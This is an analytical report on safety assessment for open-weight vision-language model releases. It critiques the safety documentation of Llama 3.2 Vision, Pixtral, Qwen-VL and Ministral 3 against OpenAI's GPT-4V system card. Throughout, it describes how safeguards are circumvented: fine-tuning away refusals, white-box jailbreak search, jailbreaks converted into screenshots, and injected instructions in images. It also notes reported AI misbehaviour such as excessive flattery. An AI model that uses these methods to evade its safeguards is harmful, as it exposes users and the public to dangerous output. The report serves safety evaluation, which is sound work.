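# Safety assessment of open-weight vision-language model releases

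## What an open-weight release hands over, and what a safety assessment must show

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, and operate a phone from screenshots. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and users send it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models known as "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training pipeline.

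A safety assessment is the set of tests and arguments that a developer or an outsider uses to judge what harm a model could do. The developer of a closed model keeps running it as a service and can correct it after release. An open-weight model is a set of files that strangers will run, alter and pass on, so the developer has to do the important part of the assessment before publishing them.

### From image to answer

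Suppose a user gives Mistral AI's Pixtral 12B model a 640-by-480-pixel photograph of a medicine label and asks what the dose is. The image encoder divides the photograph into 1,200 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder's 24 layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch that contains half a digit also reflects the other half in the neighboring patch.

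The next component is the connector, which in Pixtral is a small two-layer network that converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the size the language model uses for text. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in vector form. It receives a single sequence containing the 1,200 image tokens, markers for the ends of the image's rows, and the tokens of the question, then produces the answer one token at a time. According to *Pixtral 12B* (2024), the language model treats image tokens "identically to the text tokens".

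Alibaba's Qwen-VL series also places image tokens in the text sequence, but compresses them first. The original *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduces every image to 256 vectors. Its successor, *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), lets the number of tokens vary with the size of the image and merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring tokens into one. An image of 224 by 224 pixels starts as 256 patches and reaches the language model as 66 tokens, including two that mark the beginning and end of the image.

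Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision does not put the image in the text sequence. Its connector is a series of cross-attention layers inserted into the language model. An attention layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. It compares queries Q with keys K, each a vector of length d, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values V. In Pixtral's language model, queries, keys and values all come from a single sequence that mixes image and text. In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text, while the keys and values come from the image encoder, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains for the 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

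*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers Meta's experiments from before the Llama 3.2 release, describes the method in more detail. Meta added a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model, then trained the encoder and the new layers while keeping the language model's own weights frozen to preserve its performance on text. In the largest Llama 3 model, this connector has about 100 billion parameters, compared with 80 million in the first Qwen-VL.

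The choice of connector matters to a safety tester because it determines where the image input interacts with the model's refusal training. When image tokens are placed in the text sequence, the picture and words pass through the same layers from the start. When the language model is frozen, its text layers stay unchanged, and the picture influences the output through layers trained on other data. Neither design guarantees that a model that refuses a typed request will also refuse a photo of the same request on paper, so testers have to try both the typed and photographed versions.

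### Refusals, and the safeguards around them

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from web-scale data, because pretraining does not reliably produce refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with an answer that declines it. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more probable. Meta used both stages for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. Its safety data included borderline prompts as well as adversarial ones, because a model that learns to decline too readily will also refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

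This tuning takes little computation. By Meta's figures for the 11-billion-parameter model, the two tuning stages used 1,120 hours of processor time, less than half of one percent of the 245,000 hours used for image pretraining, and that includes tuning for helpfulness as well as safety. The figures leave out the earlier training of the underlying text model. Computation is a poor measure of how firmly a behavior is established, but other work also suggests that tuning changes a model only superficially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model. If so, a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation.

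Meta also published the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 Vision, which has not gone through this tuning. A pretrained model follows instructions less reliably, but someone who wants a model without refusal training can start with it instead of having to remove that training from the tuned version.

On a hosted service, refusals are one safeguard among several. The provider can filter every request and answer, identify its customers, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also attach watermarks or other provenance labels to the model's output. The provider still controls the model after launch, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updated filters, revoked access and, at the extreme, a complete shutdown as ways to use that control.

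These measures work because the provider owns the machine that runs the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, as Meta did, but the filter is a separate program that downloaders can choose not to run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external safeguards valuable to release but trivial to disable.

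### What a downloader can do

Anyone who downloads the model therefore runs it without filters by default, which takes no special skill. Using the other freedoms takes more skill.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can record every vector in every layer and calculate how a slight change to any pixel would shift the probability of any given answer. A customer of a hosted service gets only text and perhaps a few probabilities. The downloader's white-box access helps in searching for a jailbreak, an input that gets an answer the model was trained to refuse. It also helps outside researchers check a developer's safety claims or study how a refusal arises, and Tse and colleagues count realistic attack testing by independent teams among the main benefits of openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may also use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities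 in similar closed ones.

A downloader can replace the encoder or the connector because the parts are separable. AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2* is the image encoder of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, republished without the connector and language model. The repository *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct vision encoder and projector for Kornia* contains both the encoder and connector of an older Moonshot model, with all weights unchanged. Developers also reuse parts. Bai and colleagues, for example, initialized Qwen-VL's encoder from public OpenCLIP weights. Safety test results for a complete model do not cover a version with a different encoder. When a developer builds on a public encoder, attackers may also have had access to that encoder long before the model's release.

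Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data, is the most consequential freedom that an open-weight release gives users. Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but they run the training themselves and can inspect the data, whereas nobody inspects what a downloader does. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals without the user intending it.

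Finally, a downloader can republish a modified model. Once one competent person has removed the refusals and uploaded the altered version, others need only download it. Licences restrain some users. The Llama 3.2 terms let people copy, modify and redistribute the model but forbid them from deliberately removing safety measures, and Meta asks for contact details before the download. However, Meta cannot see when someone breaks the terms on their own computer.

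For the same reasons, a release cannot be recalled. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the paper says has more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI deleted its own copy from the web, every other copy would still work, and a corrected version would help only the people who chose to install it. The Llama licence requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates their agreement, but this is only a contractual promise, and Pixtral's Apache 2.0 licence grants its copyright permissions irrevocably.

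### The main releases

Four releases run through the chapters that follow. Three of them came out within weeks of one another.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Route from image to language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Alibaba | August 2023 | 9.6 billion | 256 vectors in the text sequence |
| Qwen2-VL | Alibaba | September 2024 | 2, 8 and 72 billion | Tokens in the text sequence, number varying with image size |
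| Pixtral 12B | Mistral AI | September 2024 | 12 billion, plus 0.4 billion for the encoder | Tokens in the text sequence, one per patch |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Meta | 25 September 2024 | 11 and 90 billion | Cross-attention layers |

At the time, these models trailed the best closed ones. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, *Pixtral 12B* reports scores of 52.0 percent for Pixtral, 60.3 percent for the largest Qwen2-VL and 68.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

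Open-weight models that read images in late 2026 include Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. NVIDIA dates Kimi K3's release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to July 2026. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the successor's release there. Smaller models are also in use. For example, *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark from April, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4.

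The gap between open-weight and closed models has shrunk since 2024, at least in some skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

A model's size limits who can exploit its release. At two bytes per parameter, Pixtral 12B needs about 25 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one good graphics processor. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 5.6 terabytes at the same precision. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, who can pay for the hardware and expertise. This limit is real, but it is a weak basis for planning because the weights stay public while hardware gets cheaper.

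### Four questions for an assessment

A safety assessment that covers only the developer's intended use of the model leaves out most of what the developer has released. A complete assessment must answer four questions.

1. **How does the model behave as released?** Testers send harmful and harmless requests, as text, as images and as combinations of the two, and count both the harmful answers and the over-refusals. They need to record which version they tested and whether a filter was running, since a score for model and filter together does not describe the files that a stranger will run alone.

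2. **How does it behave against someone with white-box access?** Here the weights stay as they are, but the attacker can use them to work out an image or a text that defeats the refusals. A good result with ordinary prompts gives little assurance about this case.

3. **What remains after fine-tuning?** Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A useful answer is therefore a cost: how much data, computation and skill the removal takes, and whether harmless fine-tuning does the same damage unintentionally.

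4. **What harm could it add without refusals?** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires an analysis of its potential harms under malicious fine-tuning. To get at this, a developer can build a helpful-only variant, a version that complies with every request, and measure what it can do in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking. The comparison that counts is with the models and tools that people already have. If refusals are cheap to remove, the decision to publish rests mainly on this answer.

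## Reading the safety documents of Llama 3.2 Vision, Pixtral and Qwen-VL

Developers usually publish a model card and a technical report along with a model's weights. The model card, a page beside the download link, describes the model, its licence, its test scores and sometimes its risks. The technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built and tested the model. Together they show which of the four questions the developer tried to answer before release.

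The documents for the main releases of 2023 and 2024 vary widely in how much they cover safety. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 Vision has a long section on responsibility and safety, Mistral AI's card for Pixtral 12B has two sentences on the subject, and the Qwen-VL paper has nothing. Meta describes a good deal of safety work but gives no safety scores, so a reader has to check what evidence supports each claim.

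### Meta's claims, one by one

Some claims in Meta's card are based on new tests with images. Others are based on work for the Llama 3 family in general, or on tests of Llama 3.1, the text-only model that Meta extended to make Llama 3.2 Vision. The rest is advice to developers who build on the model.

| Subject | What Meta claims | Basis | Method described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people in images | Meta took "dedicated measures", including evaluations | New image testing | None |
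| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | Image understanding is unlikely to raise scientific capability above Llama 3.1's | New image testing, on top of text tests | "Targeted evaluations", without details |
| Cyberattacks | Llama 3.1's tests also apply to Llama 3.2 | Text evidence carried over | Two studies of the largest Llama 3.1 model, in outline |
| Child safety | Experts assessed the risks and guided fine-tuning | Work described for Llama 3, carried over | Expert sessions with set objectives |
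| Refusal training | Llama 3.2 has the same mitigations as Llama 3 | Carried over | Types of data, without amounts |
| Adversarial test sets | Meta tested Llama models combined with filters | Card does not mention images | In outline |
| Red-teaming | Experts repeatedly tried to provoke harmful behavior | Card does not mention images | Goals and the team's fields of expertise |
| Languages | English is the only supported language for images | Limit on intended use | Not applicable |
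| Deployment | Developers should add filters and run their own tests | Advice | Not applicable |

The table has no column for results because that column would be empty. Meta does not give an attack success rate, an over-refusal rate, the size of any safety test set or the number of testers. In the same card, Meta does report 38 capability scores for the model's two sizes and estimates that training them emitted 584 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

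### What Meta tested with images

Vision-language models carry a risk that tests of text-only models would not reveal, because a user could photograph a stranger and ask for the person's name. Meta's usage policy forbids people to infer private information about others, including their identity, unless they have a legal right to do so. In the model card, Meta says it evaluated and reduced the risk of the models "uniquely identifying individuals in images". It also warns that models may not withstand adversarial prompts, and recommends that developers test for identification themselves and consider adding a separate filter. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes such a filter.

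This does not show how often the model names people. A useful result would report celebrities, whose faces appear many times in web data, separately from private individuals. It would also include over-refusals, because a model trained to avoid identifying people may refuse to read a name badge or a caption. Two error rates and the number of photographs would be enough for another team to check the claim.

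Meta's *Connect 2024* (2024), a blog post from the day of the release, gives more detail on identification, but only for Meta AI, the company's hosted assistant. Meta AI had safety tuning to detect requests to identify someone in an image, and an output filter to block answers that did so. The filter runs on Meta's service and does not come with the Llama weights. The post does not make clear whether the downloadable models had the same tuning, so it is not evidence that Llama 3.2 Vision has either measure.

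The post is more useful on general testing. Meta had evaluated each fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 for risks including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons and privacy, and it "extended" this work to vision. It ran large-scale evaluations and red-teaming with image inputs on each fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model. This is Meta's clearest statement that it tested more than one kind of harm with images. The post does not include the results, so readers cannot see whether images made any of these risks worse.

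This claim covers only the fine-tuned models. For the pretrained weights, the post describes only one safety measure, unspecified work on the pretraining data to provide "a base level of safety". The same long card appears on the download page of the pretrained 11-billion-parameter model, although the safety training it describes was for the instruction-tuned version. Someone could read the whole safety section there and then download a model that never had that training.

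Another problem is that, according to the card, Meta ran its adversarial test sets on systems that combined a Llama model with Purple Llama safeguards. These are the company's open safety tools, and they filtered both the prompts and the answers. If, for example, a model gave harmful answers to 20 of 100 test prompts and the filter stopped 15 of them, the system's attack success rate would be 5 percent, but someone who ran the weights without the filter would get 20 percent. The combined result is useful to a company that will install both parts, but only the model's result without the filter would answer the first question of an assessment.

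According to the card, Meta consulted subject-matter experts early on and used those conversations to set goals for its red team, such as extracting harmful information. The testers were specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and content integrity, and some knew particular languages and markets. Meta used their findings to improve its test sets and safety training data. The card does not name any outside organization that tested the models. It mentions industry groups, including MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, only as partners in developing standards.

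### The finding on weapons

The most specific new finding is about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Meta ran "additional targeted evaluations" on Llama 3.2 Vision and concluded that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the model's scientific capabilities compared with Llama 3.1.

This is a statement about a difference. Let U be the help that a model gives to someone trying to make such a weapon. Then

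U(Llama 3.2 Vision) = U(Llama 3.1) + Δ,

where Δ is the help added by image understanding. Meta's finding suggests that Δ is small. To conclude that the total is small, a reader also needs a result for Llama 3.1. On that model, Meta carried out uplift testing, which examines whether access to a model makes people more capable of planning or carrying out an attack. The card explains the purpose of the test but not its outcome, and mentions only chemical and biological weapons. The evidence for the larger part of the sum is therefore in the documents of an earlier release.

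For scientific knowledge, Δ was probably small. Meta added vision to an existing language model, so most of the system's knowledge of chemistry and biology came from text. The models were also weak at science. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score about 25 percent, the smaller model scored 32.8 percent and the larger 46.7 percent.

The case is weaker for practical help. A beginner using a text-only model has to describe a problem in words and may not know which details matter, but with a vision-language model they can show a photograph or a diagram. Both sizes of Llama 3.2 Vision answered more than 90 percent of questions correctly on AI2 Diagram, a test of reading scientific diagrams. An evaluation of scientific knowledge might not measure how much that skill helps a beginner, and Meta does not say whether its targeted evaluations covered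 it.

The card also does not state whether Meta tested a helpful-only variant or a model that could still refuse requests, so a reader cannot be sure whether the finding reflects the model's capability or its refusals.

### Evidence carried over from text models

For cyberattacks, Meta relied on two earlier studies of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that family, instead of running a new test. One examined whether access to the model made people more skilled or faster at hacking tasks, and the other whether the model could carry out a ransomware attack as an autonomous agent. Meta reasoned that these studies also applied to Llama 3.2 because vision is "not generally germane to cyber uplift." As with the weapons tests, the card describes the studies' purpose but not their results.

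Part of this reasoning is sound. Much of hacking is writing code and typing commands, and image input adds little to either. Llama 3.1 405B is also several times larger than the 90-billion-parameter vision model, so it was probably at least as good at the text-based parts. If the larger model gave attackers little help, the smaller one probably gave them no more.

The argument is less convincing for attacks carried out through a screen. In the same month, Wang and colleagues published tests in which Qwen2-VL operated a phone from screenshots. The 72-billion-parameter model chose the right type of action, such as a tap or a swipe, 89.6 percent of the time, and got every detail of the action right 72.1 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 70.0 and 35.3 percent on the same measures. A model with this skill could use websites and apps designed for people, which might help someone run fake accounts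 or commit fraud. Llama 3.2 Vision may have been worse at such tasks than Qwen2-VL, but the results show that vision was already relevant to some kinds of computer misuse, and that a short test would have been better than an assumption.

Cyber uplift covers only attackers who use a model as a tool. An attacker might also target an application that contains a model, for instance by placing instructions in an image that the application will read. Tests of Llama 3.1 could not cover attacks through images because the model did not accept image input.

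On child safety, Meta writes that a team of experts assessed whether the model could produce dangerous outputs, and that their findings informed fine-tuning. The details it gives are about Llama 3. Experts held in-depth sessions to pursue set objectives through several lines of attack, including the additional languages Llama 3 had learned, and content specialists looked for problems specific to particular markets. The passage does not mention images, which is a serious gap because the danger with a vision-language model may come from combining an ordinary photograph of a child with a question about it, neither of which would look harmful alone.

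Meta's blog post provides some of the missing information, since child sexual exploitation is among the risks in the program that Meta extended to vision. Some testing with images therefore probably took place. Developers have strong legal and ethical reasons not to publish the material used in such tests, but they could still publish the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

Meta also carried over its refusal training, using "the same set of safety mitigations as in Llama 3". The data was partly from human vendors and partly synthetic, and Meta used classifiers to select good examples. The vision models' instruction data included more than 3 million synthetic examples. The model card does not report how many safety examples contained images. If few or none did, the model would have had to apply refusals learned from text to images. Comparing attack success rates for typed and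 photographed versions of the same requests would have shown whether this worked.

### Limits and advice

The Llama 3.2 Vision model card lists eight supported languages for text but only English for images with text. Meta places the use of unsupported languages outside the model's intended scope, but it allows developers to fine-tune the model for other languages and makes them responsible for doing so safely. The licence withholds the vision models from people and companies based in the European Union.

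Meta's evidence probably does not extend beyond the language limit, but anyone who downloads the model can still submit a German document or ask about a photograph in Hindi. A developer that claims support for more languages needs to test more of them. Wang and colleagues advertised Qwen2-VL's ability to understand text in images in most European languages, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Vietnamese. A year later, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gave results for reading text in 39 languages, with accuracy above 70 percent in 32 of them. A model with that ability can also read harmful requests in those 32 languages.

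Much of the rest of Meta's card is advice to developers. Meta writes that Llama models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and recommends surrounding them with filters such as Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield. It also advises developers to test the model for their own application, because Meta's testing "has not covered, nor could it cover, all scenarios".

This is reasonable advice for a company building a customer service tool, which has its own reputation to protect, but it has little bearing on someone who downloads the model to misuse it. Setting these passages aside at first helps readers see how much evidence a card contains. The evidence in Meta's card is a description of image testing on several risks and one comparative finding about science.

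### The Pixtral documents

The safety content in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Pixtral-12B-2409* comes at the end. The model "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and the company hopes to work with the community on ways to make it respect guardrails, so people can use it where outputs need moderation.

"Moderation" often refers to filters around a model, and in that sense the statement would be true of almost any set of weights. The reference to making the model itself respect guardrails suggests that Mistral AI also meant refusals. The technical report, *Pixtral 12B*, does not settle the matter, because it describes a model tuned to follow instructions but reports no refusal training, red-teaming, or measurement of harmful answers or over-refusals. Pixtral may have kept some refusals from Mistral Nemo 12B, the text model it is built on, but a reader would have to test for them.

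A company can still learn from the two sentences that it should add safeguards before offering Pixtral to the public. They also suggest that the model may have few refusals to remove, so the assessment depends mainly on what the model can do. Mistral AI's documents leave that open too, because they contain no assessment of dangerous capabilities.

The paper lacks safety tests, but Mistral AI's researchers had the skill to build them. For the same paper, they built and published a new benchmark of 92 conversations about images. The images, chosen by hand, were charts, tables, PDF pages, diagrams and a few miscellaneous items. The researchers wrote reference answers, had a second group verify them and used another AI model to grade the replies from 1 to 10. A first test of harmful requests in images could have used the same method and would not have needed to be much larger.

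Pixtral's capability scores also don't show, even indirectly, how readily the model declines to answer. The standard instructions for several benchmarks said that it was not allowed to answer that a question was unanswerable, which makes sense for measuring accuracy on charts and exam questions.

### The Qwen documents

The original Qwen-VL paper has no safety section and reports no safety tests in the main text or appendices. It does describe in detail how Bai and colleagues filtered the training data. They started with 5 billion image-caption pairs, mostly from the web, and kept 1.4 billion. They discarded pairs with very small or oddly shaped images, captions that were too long or too short, emoji, characters outside English and Chinese, or a poor score on an automatic measure of how well the caption matched the image. They also removed web formatting and irregular text.

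The Qwen-VL paper describes its filtering rules clearly, but they were designed to remove low-quality image-text pairs, and none of them is about harmful content. They probably removed some harmful pairs too, but they would keep a clear, well-captioned picture of something dangerous. Meta says it filtered its pretraining data for safety, but the claim is hard to evaluate because Meta gives no method.

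The later training stages also focused on ability. The largest category of data in the second stage was reading text in images, with 24.8 million examples. For the chat version, the researchers used 350,000 instruction examples and added dialogues to teach the model to locate objects and compare several pictures. They do not mention examples of refusals. Reading text is one of the main reasons people use these models, but it also lets a model understand a harmful request in a photograph, so a developer that trains heavily on this skill has more reason to test how it can be misused.

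Qwen2-VL added many capabilities, but the main text of the paper by Wang and colleagues has no safety section. The paper presents the model as an agent that can operate phones and control robots, and reports results on phone tasks, simulated household tasks and navigation. A safety test for such an agent would check whether it refuses harmful tasks and whether text on the screen can divert it from the user's instructions. The paper measures only whether the model completes the task.

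In the paper's test of calling software tools based on an image, Qwen2-VL chose the right tool 93.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o 90.2 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4o's lower score to its "conservative approach", since it avoided using tools when it was uncertain. Neither of the test's two measures gave credit for holding back. In some applications, though, an agent that stops when unsure would be safer, and a benchmark that only rewards action will rank it lower.

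### Why a number also needs a method

*Pixtral 12B* shows why it would not have been enough for these developers to add a safety score. Mistral AI's researchers tested their competitors' models on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and found that small changes to the test could change the results substantially. The following five scores are all for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters.

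| Tester | Instructions to the model | Scoring rule | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Vague about the answer's format | Exact format required | 0.0 |
| Mistral AI | Format spelled out | Exact format required | 14.8 |
| Mistral AI | Format adapted to Llama's habits | Exact format required | 33.7 |
| Mistral AI | Format spelled out | Correct answer anywhere in the reply | 78.5 |
| Meta | Step-by-step reasoning | Relaxed accuracy | 83.4 |

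The model's ability to read charts was the same throughout, and most of the difference came from how it presented its answers, such as putting the word "Answer" in bold. Mistral AI's most lenient scoring rule would accept "6000" when the correct answer was "6", so *Pixtral 12B* treats results under it as an upper limit. When the instructions changed from vague to explicit, GPT-4o's score rose from 58.0 to 85.1 percent, but the smaller Qwen2-VL model's score fell from 83.4 to 41.2 percent.

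Safety scores have the same weakness, and harm is harder to recognize than the right number on a chart. If a tester counts every reply that contains an apology as a refusal, a model that apologizes and then answers the harmful question would get an excellent score. If the tester counts every reply without an apology as harmful, a confused description of the picture would count as a successful attack. An attack success rate means little unless the developer also publishes the number and type of prompts and the rule for judging replies.

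The table also shows the value of publishing a method. Mistral AI released its prompts and scoring code, and its researchers could explain most of the gap between their results and Meta's. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Meta's safety findings, because Meta published no figures or test set for them.

### A later release from Mistral AI

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a newer family of open-weight models from Mistral AI that can all read images. The models come in three sizes, each with pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. The benchmarks listed in the results section cover general knowledge, mathematics, code, questions about images and the quality of chat replies, but include no safety tests. On that evidence, Mistral had not added safety to its headline results in the years since Pixtral.

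The report gives more detail about preference training. The model produced two answers to each prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, predicted which one people would prefer. Mistral AI's stated aims were to match human preferences and prevent faults such as endless repetition. *Ministral 3* describes the reward model as text-based. If it did not receive the images, it could not detect an answer that was harmful only because of what was in the picture, which would be a reason to test refusals separately with images.

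The reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Mistral AI removed those steps before the reward model scored the result, so preference training did not directly influence what they contained. Anyone who runs the weights can read every step, so a safety test of these versions should examine the reasoning as well as the answer.

Safety is also harder to document for Ministral 3 because it is a family of nine models. All nine use a frozen copy of the same image encoder, but their language models and training differ. A result for the largest instruction-tuned model would not show how the smallest reasoning model behaves, and the three pretrained versions have had no preference training. A single safety score for the family would be as ambiguous as a single card for both versions of Llama 3.2 Vision.

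### The four releases compared

The entries for outside testers refer to organizations that a developer names as having tested the model's safety before release.

| Model | Safety tests with images | Safety numbers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Identification of people, scientific capability, and general evaluations and red-teaming with image inputs | None | None named; Meta consulted subject-matter experts |
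| Pixtral 12B | None in the card or paper | None | None named |
| Qwen-VL | None in the paper | None | None named |
| Qwen2-VL | None in the paper's main text | None | None named |

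## Comparing them with the documents of closed launches

None of the documents for Llama 3.2 Vision, Pixtral or Qwen-VL contains a safety score for image input. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) contains several. It came out on 25 September 2023, a month after Qwen-VL, before Pixtral, and exactly a year before Llama 3.2 Vision. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, was available only as a hosted service. A system card covers that whole service, including its filters.

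Mistral AI and Meta could have read the GPT-4V card before their releases, so it is a fair measure of what a developer could have tested and reported at the time.

### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training the model in 2022 and began giving people early access in March 2023, six months before the card. One group of testers came through Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind people and people with low vision. Nearly 200 of them tried an app that described photographs from their phones. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. They found that the model could make errors confidently, such as describing an item that was not on a menu. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross a street.

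More than a thousand other early users tried the model over three months. OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August to see how often they asked the model to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI used the findings to refine its tests and safeguards. An open-weight developer could do the same by hosting a model for a few months before publishing the files.

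OpenAI also recruited outside experts to look for failures and named 25 of them in the card. The company grouped their most useful findings under six headings: scientific skill, medical advice, stereotyping, disinformation, hateful content and weaknesses in handling images. This work was qualitative, so it shows what kinds of failure are possible but not how common they are.

### The refusal rates

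OpenAI ran its own tests to measure rates. One of the four main results includes a safeguard outside the model, so the four do not all measure the same thing.

| Test | Result | What OpenAI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to identify a person | More than 98 percent refused | The model, steered to refuse such requests |
| Requests for ungrounded inferences | 100 percent refused | The model after safety training |
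| Requests for illicit advice | 97.2 percent refused | The model after safety training |
| Harmful text requests turned into screenshots | 100 percent refused | The model together with a separate refusal system |

For the identification test, OpenAI used photographs of celebrities and politicians from public datasets, and photographs of its own employees to represent less public people. The card gives one refusal rate for all these groups, so a reader cannot tell whether the model refused to identify private people as often as famous ones. It also reports that the model's accuracy at naming people fell to zero. If both figures come from the same photographs, the few replies that were not refusals did not give the right name either.

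An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that the picture cannot support, such as one about a stranger's personality or how dangerous they are. OpenAI used examples from its red-teaming to train the model to refuse requests for such inferences.

The training for illicit advice covered requests that are harmful only when the words and the picture are combined. OpenAI took harmful requests from its text data, replaced some of the words with pictures and had people discard the poor examples. It also built some of its test prompts this way. If the illicit-advice test used those prompts, the 97.2 percent mainly measures how the model handles the kind of prompt it was trained on, and it might do worse on other combinations of words and pictures.

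Software that scans typed prompts for known jailbreaks cannot detect them in images, so OpenAI converted a large set of text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether images offered a way around its defenses. It also added a filter that extracts text from images and scores it for harmful content. The 100 percent result in the screenshot tests met the company's internal target but, as in Meta's tests of Llama with filters, it reflects the model and a separate safeguard together.

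OpenAI does not give the number of prompts behind any of these rates, which matters even for a perfect score. If a model refuses all n independent test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level, or 3 percent for 100 prompts and 0.3 percent for 1,000.

The card also lacks an over-refusal rate, although early testing had shown that refusals could withhold descriptions users wanted. Blind users repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including those of their own family, and OpenAI was still working on a way to describe people without naming them. The company called its refusals about people "fairly broad but imperfect". A test on harmless photographs of people would have shown how often the model refused unnecessarily.

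### The failures OpenAI disclosed

The card's red-teaming section has the weakest counterpart in the open documents, because OpenAI describes specific failures there. The model sometimes merged two neighboring labels in a scientific diagram into a term that does not exist. It misidentified drugs, including fentanyl and cocaine, from drawings of their chemical structure. It gave different answers to the same question about a medical scan and could confuse the patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical use.

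The model's refusals did not always carry over from text to images. It usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but when testers showed it a picture of a hate figure or group without the name, it sometimes wrote songs or poems of praise. Tests that used only typed requests would have missed this problem. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that it had not covered all of them.

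The card gives less evidence about weapons risks than Meta's does. OpenAI carried over its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from GPT-4 because it judged that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in those areas. Meta reached a similar conclusion about Llama 3.2 Vision, but only after running targeted evaluations. OpenAI's own red team gave some reason to doubt OpenAI's judgment. It found that the model could understand specialized images from scientific papers and would give information about making a dangerous synthetic opioid, though with errors. The errors probably limited the harm at the time, but they would be a poor reason to skip targeted evaluations of a more accurate model.

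### Item by item

| Item | GPT-4V | Llama 3.2 Vision | Pixtral 12B and Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests with images | Identification, inferences about people, illicit advice, text in images and others | Identification, scientific capability, general evaluations and red-teaming | None reported |
| Safety scores | Several refusal rates | None | None |
| Number of test prompts | Not given | Not given | Not applicable |
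| Over-refusal rate | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Outside testers | 25 named experts, plus early users | None named | None named |
| Specific failures with images | Many, with examples | None; general warnings only | None related to misuse |
| Safety changes before launch | Refusal training with images, a filter for text in images | Red-team findings fed into safety training, without examples | None reported |

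GPT-4V's documentation is clearly better than the others on scores, outside testers and disclosed failures. Little of that advantage depends on keeping the weights private. A developer can collect photographs, convert text prompts to screenshots, count refusals and describe failures equally well for a model whose weights it plans to release. The exceptions are the filters and user monitoring.

The table compares what developers disclosed, so it does not show that GPT-4V was the safer model. Meta may have had refusal rates as good as OpenAI's and not published them, but users cannot tell from the documents.

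### What newer closed cards report about images

Later cards from OpenAI cover many more subjects, and image input has become a small part of them. The *GPT-4o System Card* covers a model that could also listen and speak. It describes a final red-teaming phase in which 65 people used the model through the voice mode of a phone app, with instructions that emphasized the risks of audio. OpenAI also evaluated text and vision, but the number of testers does not measure how thoroughly anyone examined images.

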